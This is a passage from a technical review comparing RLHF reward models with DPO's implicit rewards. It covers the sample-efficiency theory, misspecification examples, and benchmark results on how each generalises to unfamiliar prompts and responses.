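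They also use the table to explain earlier experiments, attributing DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper to a weak reward model and PPO's wins in later studies to good ones. These explanations are plausible, but the table can fit either result unless someone measures the reward model's strength independently of which method won.

### Why a reward might be easier to learn than a policy

The reward model and DPO learn from the same preference pairs, so fitting a reward model first has no obvious advantage.

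*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation, which Shi and colleagues summarise. It depends on a generation-verification gap, which exists when good answers are harder to produce than to recognise. For example, anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a completed grid in a minute, but filling one in takes search. A reward model for sudoku therefore needs to learn only the rules, whereas a policy has to learn how to solve the puzzles.

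Many different policies fit a limited set of preference pairs about equally well, and DPO may end up with any of them. RLHF first fits a simple reward that explains the pairs, then searches only among policies that are optimal for that reward. This leaves far fewer candidates, so fewer labels are enough to find a good one. The policy must still learn to produce high-scoring answers in the second stage, but this takes computation instead of labels.

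If this is right, the advantage should carry over to new prompts of the same kind, because the rules of sudoku are the same for every puzzle. It should disappear where checking an answer is as hard as writing it. A reward model that learned from ordinary conversations to prefer clear, complete answers can't distinguish a correct drug dose from a wrong one unless it has also learned the correct dose. In that case the policy may have learned it too, because it usually starts from the same pretrained model.

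Swamy and colleagues also proved that RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies when their models can express the same rewards, so the explanation works only if one is easier to learn than the other. Shi and colleagues say their experiments support the hypothesis. In one, training the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia on fresh responses did little to improve DPO. They took this as a sign that the policy was mis-specified, because in their theory fresh responses can't fix a policy that is unable to express the right answer.

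### Counting the labels

Shi and colleagues try to quantify the advantage of simple rewards. They consider responses of two tokens. Each token has d features, but the reward for the first token depends on only k of them, so a reward model has to find k important weights. A DPO policy's choice of first token must also reflect how good the second is likely to be. In the example, that depends on all d features, so DPO has d weights to estimate.

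Error here is the mean squared difference between the true and learned reward gaps, and n is the number of preference pairs. For DPO, the error is at least of order d/n, whatever the fitting procedure. For the reward model, it is at most of order k log d / n if the procedure searches every possible set of k features. A more practical procedure, which penalises large weights, only guarantees an error of at most order √(k log d / n).

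Take 1,000 features, of which 10 matter. Ignoring constants, the formulas give:

| Preference pairs | DPO, d/n | Reward model, full search | Reward model, weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0069 | 0.083 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000069 | 0.0083 |

With 10,000 pairs, full search gives the reward model an error about 14 times smaller than DPO's, while the weight penalty gives one only slightly smaller than DPO's. But the lower limit on DPO's error is proved only when n is at least of order d², which is a million here, so the theorem doesn't cover the first row. It does cover the second row, where full search keeps its 14-fold advantage but the weight penalty's guarantee is eight times worse than d/n. The same problem arises for other values, because the penalty's guarantee is better than d/n only when n is below d² / (k log d), and the limit on DPO requires n to be above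 d². The theorem therefore never shows that the weight penalty, which is the practical method, is better than DPO. The penalty may still be better, because its guarantee is only an upper limit on its error.

Full search is infeasible at this size because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. The ordinary reward-model loss that developers use involves neither procedure, and its guarantee in this setting is of order d/n, the same as DPO's. The theorem therefore proves that the structure of a simple reward can reduce the number of labels needed, but not that standard RLHF benefits from it. Shi and colleagues also note that the proof doesn't extend directly to responses of three or more tokens.

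Their experiment on this point used the ordinary loss. They trained GPT-2 Large both as a reward model and with DPO on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, using separate labels for which response was better and which was safer. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model came to outperform DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. This supports the idea that explicit rewards need less data, at least for one small model tested on held-out pairs from its own training dataset.

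An earlier comparison, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), had more mixed results. It studied rewards and policies built from d linear features. According to Shi and colleagues, the error from having only n preference pairs is of order √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO. With 1,000 features and 10,000 pairs, RLHF's figure is 0.32, while DPO's is 0.1 if β is 1 and 1.0 if β is 0.1. DPO's error falls faster as n grows, and it drops below RLHF's once n exceeds d/β². With 1,000 features, that threshold is 1,000 pairs if β is 1 and 100,000 if β is 0.1.

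Unlike Shi and colleagues, Nika and colleagues judged policies by their reward alone, without subtracting the KL penalty, and did not assume that only a few features matter. These differences in assumptions shift the theoretical advantage from one method to the other.

### How DPO can go wrong with unlimited data

In the example with two good responses, DPO merely fails to improve on the reference policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) argues that this example depends on an artificial symmetry. Using the same restricted policy with different rewards, the paper shows that DPO can make a policy worse.

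The example has three responses, with rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, for an average reward of 1. The policy being trained has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of A therefore lowers that of B.

Suppose almost all the preference pairs compare A with C. The labels correctly favour A, and DPO fits them by increasing θ. At β = 2, the best fit to those pairs is θ = 0.5. The probability of A rises to 0.51, and that of B, the best response, falls to 0.19. The average reward drops from 1 to 0.88, and more data of the same kind would not prevent this.

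RLHF with an accurate reward model moves in the opposite direction. At the same β, its optimum is near θ = −0.33, which gives B a probability of 0.45 and raises the average reward to 1.13. DPO would also have moved in the right direction if most of the pairs had compared A with B. DPO's result therefore depends on which comparisons are common in the dataset, which would not matter for a well-specified model with enough data.

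More generally, DPO finds the implicit reward, among those its policy can express, whose predicted label probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs. These weights matter only if the policy can't express the true reward, in which case DPO fits common comparisons at the expense of rare ones. The same applies across prompts that share a network's parameters, so the mix of labelled prompts can affect the policy's answers to any prompt.

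An explicit reward model minimises the same loss, so it also learns only the closest weighted fit when it can't express the true reward. The example compares a restricted policy trained with DPO to an RLHF policy whose reward model is assumed to be perfect. With only a few comparisons involving B, a real reward model might also have scored B badly.

Gopalan and colleagues also propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which needs no reward model. It adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training response and penalises corrections that would change the policy RLHF produces. The corrections can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When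 they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. DPO therefore gained little from training on a different kind of data, and changing its loss closed much of the gap with training on MMLU-Pro questions. This suggests that some of DPO's weakness on unfamiliar prompts may have a cause other than the lack of an explicit reward model. The study did not test an RLHF policy, so it doesn't show whether RLHF or direct training handles such prompts better.

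Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate the problem in the reference policy instead. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if, for every pair,

log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

which means that the reference policy must not favour the losing response too strongly. Otherwise, they say, DPO rewards an improvement over the reference policy even if the policy still prefers the worse response.

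For example, the reference policy might give the better of two responses to a prompt a probability of 1% and the worse one 99%. If the better response scores 1 higher and β is 1, the condition fails, because the left side is −4.6 and the right side is −1. RLHF's optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by e, which raises its probability to only 2.7%. Fitting DPO to the true label probability of 73.1% gives an implicit reward gap of 1, so the resulting policy also gives the better response a probability of 2.7%.

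The two methods therefore give the same result even though the condition fails. Yang and colleagues' formula for RLHF's optimum holds whether or not the condition does, and they acknowledge that RLHF would also favour the worse response when the condition fails. The condition identifies a case in which the KL penalty is too strong for either method to overcome a bad starting point. It doesn't explain why RLHF should do better than DPO, on new prompts or old ones.

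Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck before it corrects such a pair, because its updates shrink as the policy improves on the reference. Their method adds a margin to the DPO loss. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, it achieved a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO, but they did not compare it with RLHF.

### From familiar prompts to new ones

Shi and colleagues allow for many prompts in their results on unlimited data, but they evaluate each policy on the same distribution of prompts that supplied the labels. In their result on sparse rewards, they leave out prompts and measure error on the training pairs. A theorem about prompt shift needs an assumption that links the labelled prompts to the new ones.

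Overlap between the labelled prompts and new prompts may link a reward's error on one to its error on the other. Suppose 10% of the labelled prompts are medical and 90% are about cooking, and users later ask about each equally often. Medical questions are then five times as common as they were in training. If they are of the same kind as before, a reward's average error on the new mix can be at most five times its average error on the old one. This upper limit applies to both explicit and implicit rewards. If an explicit reward had one tenth of the implicit reward's error on the old mix, its upper limit on the new mix would also be one tenth as high, but a lower limit does not by itself guarantee a lower error. If users start asking about law, which never appeared among the labelled prompts, the ratio of new to old frequency is infinite and there is no upper limit.

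Shared structure is another possible link. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the labelled pairs vary in all of those features, then training recovers weights that are also valid for legal questions. Shi and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to turn a bound on errors on the training pairs into a bound on the quality of a policy that produces other responses. Even if the pairs vary about equally in every direction, as they assume, this step loosens the bound by a factor of √d, where d is the number of features, or about 32 for 1,000 features. A language model has to learn its features, and they may represent a legal question badly. Since the reward model and the policy usually start as copies of the same network, assuming good features does not by itself favour either method.

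## How well each kind of reward ranks answers to new prompts

Lin and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward on the same preference pairs and had them rank pairs from elsewhere. Explicit reward models had a modest advantage on this unfamiliar data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) also found an advantage for explicit reward models when only the wording of the responses changed, but implicit rewards did better when both kinds were trained on chat and tested on maths and code.

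### Training on one dataset and testing on five others

Lin and colleagues used six datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Who picked the better response | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with Anthropic's Claude | People | 115,000 |
| Arena | Conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models | People | 22,000 |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions from many existing datasets | GPT-4 | 340,000 |
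| Nectar | Chat prompts and instructions from several sources | GPT-4 | 365,000 |
| WebGPT | Questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum | People | 13,000 |
| Summarisation | Summaries of Reddit posts | People | 92,000 |

They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, Arena or UltraFeedback, using three random seeds, then tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other five datasets. The table gives ranking accuracy in percent, averaged over the seeds. The last two columns are also averaged over the five other datasets.

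| Model | Training data | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
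| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

The explicit reward model was more accurate in every row on the other datasets, including the four rows where the implicit reward was more accurate on the training dataset. Across individual runs, Lin and colleagues found the explicit reward model more accurate in 52.4% of comparisons on familiar data and 95.2% on unfamiliar data. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 20 out of 21 comparisons, although three models, three training sets and three seeds should give 27. They report that the implicit reward's accuracy on unfamiliar data was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

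Averaged over the nine rows, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward are equally accurate on the training dataset, at about 77%. On the other datasets, the explicit reward model averages 66.3% and the implicit reward 63.5%. Accuracy therefore fell by about 10 points for the explicit reward model and about 13 for the implicit reward, so most of the drop was common to both. Noisy labels explain some of this shared drop. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the achievable accuracy on older test sets such as HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries at roughly 60% to 70%, because their labellers often disagreed.

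The other datasets also differ in how new their prompts are. Nectar takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so it partly tests how a reward trained on either one ranks new responses to familiar prompts.

The training settings could also matter, given how small the gap is. Lin and colleagues chose them by the two Gemma models' accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and kept them for every other combination. The explicit reward model was trained for one pass over the data, and DPO for two passes with β at 0.03. With three passes and β at 0.1, DPO on Gemma-7B would have scored 80.4% on those pairs instead of 80.5%. Settings that nearly tie on familiar pairs may differ by a few points on unfamiliar ones, and the study reports only the chosen setting there. Tuning on familiar data is the right procedure, since a developer can't tune on prompts that haven't arrived yet, but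 it leaves open how much of the gap is due to DPO in general rather than to these settings.

### Where the implicit reward was more accurate

Lin and colleagues also report Gemma-2B's results separately for each unfamiliar dataset, and the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward model in 4 of the 15 cases. After training on Arena, it ranked 67.0% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly against 66.2% for the explicit reward model, and 68.8% of Nectar pairs against 67.8%. After training on HH-RLHF, it was ahead by 1.3 points on summaries and by less than a tenth of a point on WebGPT. The explicit reward model's largest lead was on Nectar after training on HH-RLHF, where it scored 68.9% against 64.0%.

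These separate results don't quite match the averages above. For Gemma-2B trained on Arena, the explicit reward model averages 61.2% and the implicit reward 60.4%, a gap of 0.8 points, compared with 3.0 points in the main results.

A larger exception appeared on RewardBench, the benchmark that Lambert and colleagues built from chat, safety and reasoning prompts. The figures are again for Gemma-2B:

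| Training data | Reward | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Explicit | 89.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
| Arena | Implicit | 95.8 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 73.6 | 60.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Explicit | 89.3 | 40.4 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Implicit | 65.6 | 47.7 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Explicit | 95.8 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 83.0 | 69.4 |
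| UltraFeedback | Implicit | 93.8 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 63.8 |

Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward did better after training on Arena because two of the four sections consist of chat. That can't be the whole explanation, because the implicit reward's biggest lead was in reasoning. The training data mattered at least as much as the kind of reward. Both Arena-trained rewards ranked fewer than 40% of the safety pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, while both HH-RLHF-trained rewards ranked more than two thirds correctly. HH-RLHF contains labels about harmful requests, whereas Arena's voters mostly judged ordinary conversations.

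### Changing only the prompts or only the responses

Lin and colleagues also used Gemma-2B in the tests described earlier, which separately examined prompt shift (from Reddit posts to news articles) and response shift (new answers to UltraFeedback prompts). The explicit reward model was more accurate in both, though they report the results only as bar charts, without exact figures. Of their tests, only the news one comes close to isolating prompt shift, and it covers one small model and one task. The same labellers judged the Reddit and news summaries, but the summaries themselves also changed, since those of news articles contain different words from those of Reddit posts.

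Razin and colleagues separated the two kinds of change more clearly, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback. To test a change of wording, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback's test set and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses or translate them into French or Spanish. To test a change of subject, they used the maths and code pairs from RewardBench and the maths pairs from RewardMATH. They repeated the experiment with RewardMATH as the training data, treating RewardBench's maths pairs as a change of wording and its chat and code pairs as a change of subject.

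| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is the closest to what people mean by generalising to new prompts. The implicit reward was 10 points more accurate than the explicit reward there, despite being 11 points less accurate on held-out pairs. In the last row, neither reward did noticeably better than guessing on chat or code, even though the explicit reward model had learned to recognise correct maths almost perfectly.

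Other results, however, favour explicit reward models on reasoning. In the RewardBench results above, the explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% on maths and code and the implicit reward 71.7%, and the review by Zeng and colleagues also found the explicit model well ahead on reasoning. The studies used different models, and Razin and colleagues included RewardMATH in their average, which may account for some of the disagreement. Their DPO runs also seem to have gone differently, since their implicit rewards ranked only 64.6% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 75% to 82% for those of Lin and colleagues.

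The maths pairs may partly explain why the implicit rewards did better. According to Lambert and colleagues, RewardBench's maths section pairs a human-written reference answer with an incorrect answer from a model. A reward could therefore rank these pairs correctly from writing style alone. Razin and colleagues do not explain the result, and they leave it to later work to find out whether implicit rewards consistently do better under some shifts.

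### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

Razin and colleagues do explain the result on new wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal state after reading the whole response. Write h(x, y) for that state, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. If training adjusts only the final scoring layer, one step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by

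Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η · g · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)⟩

where η is the learning rate, g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which measures how closely two lists of numbers align. The score rises if the new response resembles the winner more than the loser. The words themselves don't enter the formula, so a lesson about "Certainly" can carry over to "Of course".

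The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose every response is a single token and training changes only the output layer, which has a separate row of weights for each token. A token's log-probability is the inner product of its row with the internal state, minus a normalising term that is the same for all tokens. This term cancels when DPO compares the preferred response with the rejected one, so each step changes only the rows of those two tokens. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep their original rows, and the difference between their implicit rewards stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that ranking accuracy on such tokens remains at exactly 50%, regardless of the amount of training data or the quality of the internal states.

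With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than that, because raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of a synonym. In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which were always the winners, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly, on new prompts as well as training prompts. When the researchers replaced the responses with paraphrases, the explicit reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%, so they ranked almost every pair backwards.

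Using eight fixed responses makes it unusually easy to learn words instead of meanings, and the effect was much smaller with UltraFeedback. But the experiment shows that the weakness is with new wording, because new prompts alone did no harm. Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by Im and Li (2025) that implicit rewards can generalise well to unseen prompts when the possible responses stay the same. This is of limited practical help because new prompts can require different responses. An answer about tenancy law, for example, needs words that rarely appear in answers about cooking.

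Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank answers correctly even if the model has not learned to produce correct ones. This counts against the competing explanation, discussed in the theory above, that implicit rewards rank badly because DPO must also learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. In their proof, an implicit reward scores every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ, while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ and β both at 0.1, that factor is 2.7, so a model that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a correct answer could learn to rank all the answers correctly and still have a chance of less than three in a trillion.

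One experiment tested whether the difficulty of producing answers explains differences in ranking accuracy. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training with a 1-billion-parameter model, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%, even though the DPO-trained model never produced a valid cycle. The difficulty of producing answers therefore doesn't seem to explain differences in ranking accuracy, though it may still explain differences between finished policies.

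Two other differences between explicit and implicit rewards also did not explain the gap. Explicit reward models use only the final internal state, whereas implicit rewards depend on the state at every token. Implicit rewards also subtract the reference policy's log-probability. Razin and colleagues removed each difference in turn, and the gap remained. They also tested a generative reward model, which scores a response by the probability a language model gives to the token "Yes" when prompted to judge whether the response is good. It behaved like an ordinary explicit reward model.

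### Using each reward to label new responses

A gap of a few points in ranking accuracy could matter a good deal or hardly at all, depending on how developers use the scores. Lin and colleagues tested one use, iterative DPO. They trained both rewards on UltraFeedback with Gemma-2B, starting the policy from the DPO model, and then had each reward label the policy's responses to a different set of prompts. They measured the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

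| Source of the new labels | Before preference training | After DPO | After one more round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Two rounds with the explicit reward model added 3.8 points, compared with 1.0 for two rounds with the implicit reward. This difference is large relative to the accuracy gap between the two rewards. Part of the reason may be that the implicit reward comes from the same policy it labels data for, and by the earlier argument that policy has little to learn from its own scores. The explicit reward model is a separate network and makes different errors.

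Lin and colleagues attribute the result to the explicit reward model's robustness to new prompts and responses. But for this model and training set, the explicit reward model was already 2.7 points more accurate on familiar pairs, and 3.6 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones, so a similar result might have appeared even if the prompts had not changed. Better ranking also does not always lead to a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

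### Public models on shared benchmarks

No published study seems to compare explicit and DPO rewards trained on the same pairs in models larger than 8 billion parameters. Benchmarks of public models include larger ones, but the models were trained on different data, so a difference between explicit and DPO entries may come from the data or the base model.

Lambert and colleagues evaluated more than 80 models on the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench, where random guessing scores 50%. The best explicit reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3, scored 89.0% overall. Tülu 2 DPO, with 70 billion parameters and an older base model, scored 76.1%. The difference was larger on four older collections of human preferences, including HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries. The explicit reward models in the top 20 scored 71% to 75% on these, and the DPO models scored 48% to 56%.

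On the older collections, the explicit reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored 75.3% and the DPO-trained Zephyr-7B-alpha scored 53.5%, although both were built on Mistral 7B. Some explicit reward models had trained on the same collections, which would make the test easier for them, but the Starling reward models had not, and the larger of these still scored 71.4%. The DPO models did better elsewhere. On the hard chat section, for example, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 70.2%, ahead of several explicit reward models with much higher overall scores.

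In contrast, *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 models and found that DPO models ranked pairs better than comparable explicit reward models. Its pairs test whether a reward responds to small changes in content and ignores differences in style. If implicit rewards respond strongly to individual tokens, as Razin and colleagues argue, they might do better when two similar answers differ by a single wrong word. That could explain why the two benchmarks disagree, though this is only a guess.

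*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compares two more closely matched models, an explicit reward model and a DPO model from the Tülu 3 family, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4%. In picking the best of four responses, the explicit reward model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, where guessing gives 25%. The two models may not have been trained on the same preference pairs, but the difference is in the same direction as the one Lin and colleagues found.

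The benchmark is a demanding test of whether a reward takes the prompt into account. Each of its 1,097 cases has four responses in different styles and four prompts, each calling for a different response. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward that gave each response the same score whatever the prompt would pick the right response for one prompt in four and rank exactly half the pairs correctly, because the winner for one prompt is a loser for the others. A reward model therefore can't beat chance by scoring only general features of good writing, which it might learn from any preference data.

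### How accurate explicit reward models are on unfamiliar prompts

An explicit reward model can be more accurate than an implicit one and still be unreliable. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts to test how well reward models generalise from examples people can judge to ones they can't, and gathered the 15 hardest into a benchmark called GENIES. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced RewardBench's reused prompts with new ones from people. The table shows both sets of results alongside those from the other benchmarks.

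| Test | What changes | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, LLaMA-30B | From Python programming to US history | 84% | 50% |
| Clymer and colleagues, LLaMA-30B | From easy to much harder pattern puzzles | 75% | 50% |
| GENIES (the 15 hardest shifts) | Varies | Close to or below guessing on 6 of the 15 | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | New human-written prompts | About 20 points lower than on RewardBench, on average | 25% in most sections |
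| RM-Bench, Nemotron-340B-Reward | Small errors and differences in style | 69.5% | 50% |
| RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward | The same, with style pointing to the wrong answer | 46.6% | 50% |
| RMGAP, best model | Prompts that call for a particular style | 70.0% of pairs | 50% |

The step from Python to US history looks like the kind of transfer that advocates of RLHF hope for. Clymer and colleagues call it misleading. They found that their reward models tended to prefer responses that the pretrained language model already considered probable, and good answers are often more probable than bad ones. A reward model can then rank history answers well without having learned from the programming examples what it means to follow an instruction. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues use the measure

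(S − Z) / T

in which S is the accuracy on the new task after training on the old one, Z is the accuracy from simply choosing the more probable response, and T is the accuracy after training on the new task. If S were 84%, Z 80% and T 90%, the reward model would have reached most of the accuracy available, but the measure would be only 0.04.

Clymer and colleagues also wrote examples in which the more natural response is the wrong one. In a simplified version, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and says not to answer in capitals, even though using capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often failed when the prompt offered such a bribe. They concluded that the models had learned to recognise what a typical person on the internet might write. On the 15 hardest shifts, methods that worked on the network's internal states did better than standard fine-tuning,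 but the six failures in the table also came from these methods. Clymer and colleagues tested no DPO models, so their results can't show whether implicit rewards share the problem.

Some of the 20-point fall on RewardBench 2 must come from its format. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the benchmark as 1,865 cases in six sections, with one good response and three bad ones per case in every section except the one for ties. A reward has to score the good response above all three bad ones. If it ranked 90% of pairs correctly and its errors were independent, it would succeed in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of cases. Errors on the same prompt are usually related, so the fall caused by the format would be smaller than this. The rest of the 20 points could come from harder prompts, or from earlier benchmarks using prompts the models had already seen.

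The larger models tested on RMGAP were no more accurate than the best explicit reward model, which has 8 billion parameters. Zhou and Li used Qwen3-235B and the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025, as generative reward models by asking them to rank all four responses. They ranked 69.8% and 67.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for the explicit model. Their rankings also changed with the phrasing of the prompt. Qwen3-235B gave the same order across three paraphrases of a request 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the explicit model.

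## How the trained models perform on prompts unlike their training data

Users see a policy's answers, not how the reward used to train it ranks answers. Testing the finished-policy claim (C) requires comparing RLHF and DPO policies on a kind of prompt that neither was trained on. Few published experiments do this. Most studies cited for the claim omit one of the two methods or use prompts similar to those in training.

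### From Reddit posts to news articles

In an early direct test, Rafailov and colleagues trained a DPO policy and a PPO policy to summarise Reddit posts, then gave both policies news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Both started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each news summary with the dataset's reference summary, using the Reddit instructions with "forum post" changed to "news article".

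The table shows how often each policy won. Temperature controls how randomly the policy chooses each token. At 0, it always picks the most probable one. Rafailov and colleagues used 0 and 0.25 on the news articles because these had worked best on Reddit.

| Policy | Reddit posts, temperature 0 | News articles, temperature 0 | News articles, temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | about 61% | 36% | 31% |
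| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

At temperature 0, DPO's lead over PPO in win rate grew from about 4 points on Reddit to 10 on news. PPO's win rate fell 31 points and DPO's about 25. PPO's odds of winning fell by a factor of 3.8 and DPO's by 2.8, so the difference isn't just because PPO started lower. The policy trained with an explicit reward model therefore did worse on the new prompts and lost more in moving to them, the opposite of what (C) predicts.

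PPO did worse even though, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, it also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts. But these were the same kind of posts as the labelled ones, and news was equally new to both policies, so this test doesn't measure whether unlabelled news articles would have helped PPO. The extra posts may have hurt if more practice on Reddit made PPO's summaries too specialised. Checking this would require training a second PPO policy on the labelled posts alone.

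This result refutes the claim that RLHF always does better on new prompts. It can't show that DPO usually does, because it covers only one pair of datasets, both for summarisation. The judge, GPT-4, is also a weak point because Rafailov and colleagues checked it against people only on Reddit summaries, and it may have different biases when it compares news summaries.

The PPO policy may also have been a weak example of PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available 6-billion-parameter PPO model on Anthropic's dialogue data and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat a 2.8-billion-parameter model with no preference training. This was not the summarisation model, but the result shows that a PPO model of the time could be a weak baseline.

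In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) also trained models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, using LLaMA 7B. They compared a PPO policy with a supervised fine-tuned model and with best-of-16 sampling from that model. They didn't train a DPO policy, so their results compare RLHF with imitation but not with direct training on preference pairs.

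Best-of-16 did best on both kinds of text, followed by RLHF and then supervised fine-tuning. All three did worse on news, and by similar amounts. Kirk and colleagues concluded that none of the methods had a particular advantage in generalisation here.

Their reward model, however, performed nearly as well on the news pairs, ranking 71.6% of them correctly, compared with 75.8% of the Reddit pairs. Even that small drop may not reflect a real loss of accuracy, because the people who labelled the news summaries agreed with each other less often.

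The reward model's accuracy on news articles therefore did not prevent the PPO policy's drop. PPO had used the reward model only on Reddit posts. Best-of-16 used it to choose among the fine-tuned model's answers on the news articles, and kept its full lead over that model. To benefit from a reward model that generalises well, developers may need to apply it to the new prompts, during training or afterwards.

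### Instructions with several steps

Kirk and colleagues also tested instruction following, with two shifts of different sizes. They used models from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project that had fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on machine-generated instructions and then trained it further with RLHF. There were three sets of test prompts:

- new instructions generated in the same way as the training ones
- AlpacaEval, which draws on several public collections of instructions and conversations
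- Sequential Instructions, in which each prompt asks for several steps that often build on one another.

RLHF beat both alternatives on all three sets. Performance fell by about the same amount for all three methods between the familiar instructions and AlpacaEval. On Sequential Instructions, the hardest set, it fell much less for RLHF than for supervised fine-tuning.

The clearest evidence for RLHF comes from a single test set, and these results depend partly on how generalisation is measured. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with each other instead of with a reference, RLHF's win rate against supervised fine-tuning rose by about 3.5 points from the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval, so by that measure RLHF generalised better even under the smaller shift. According to the paper's abstract, RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, particularly under larger shifts, but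 the discussion describes the results as mixed after controlling for performance on familiar prompts.

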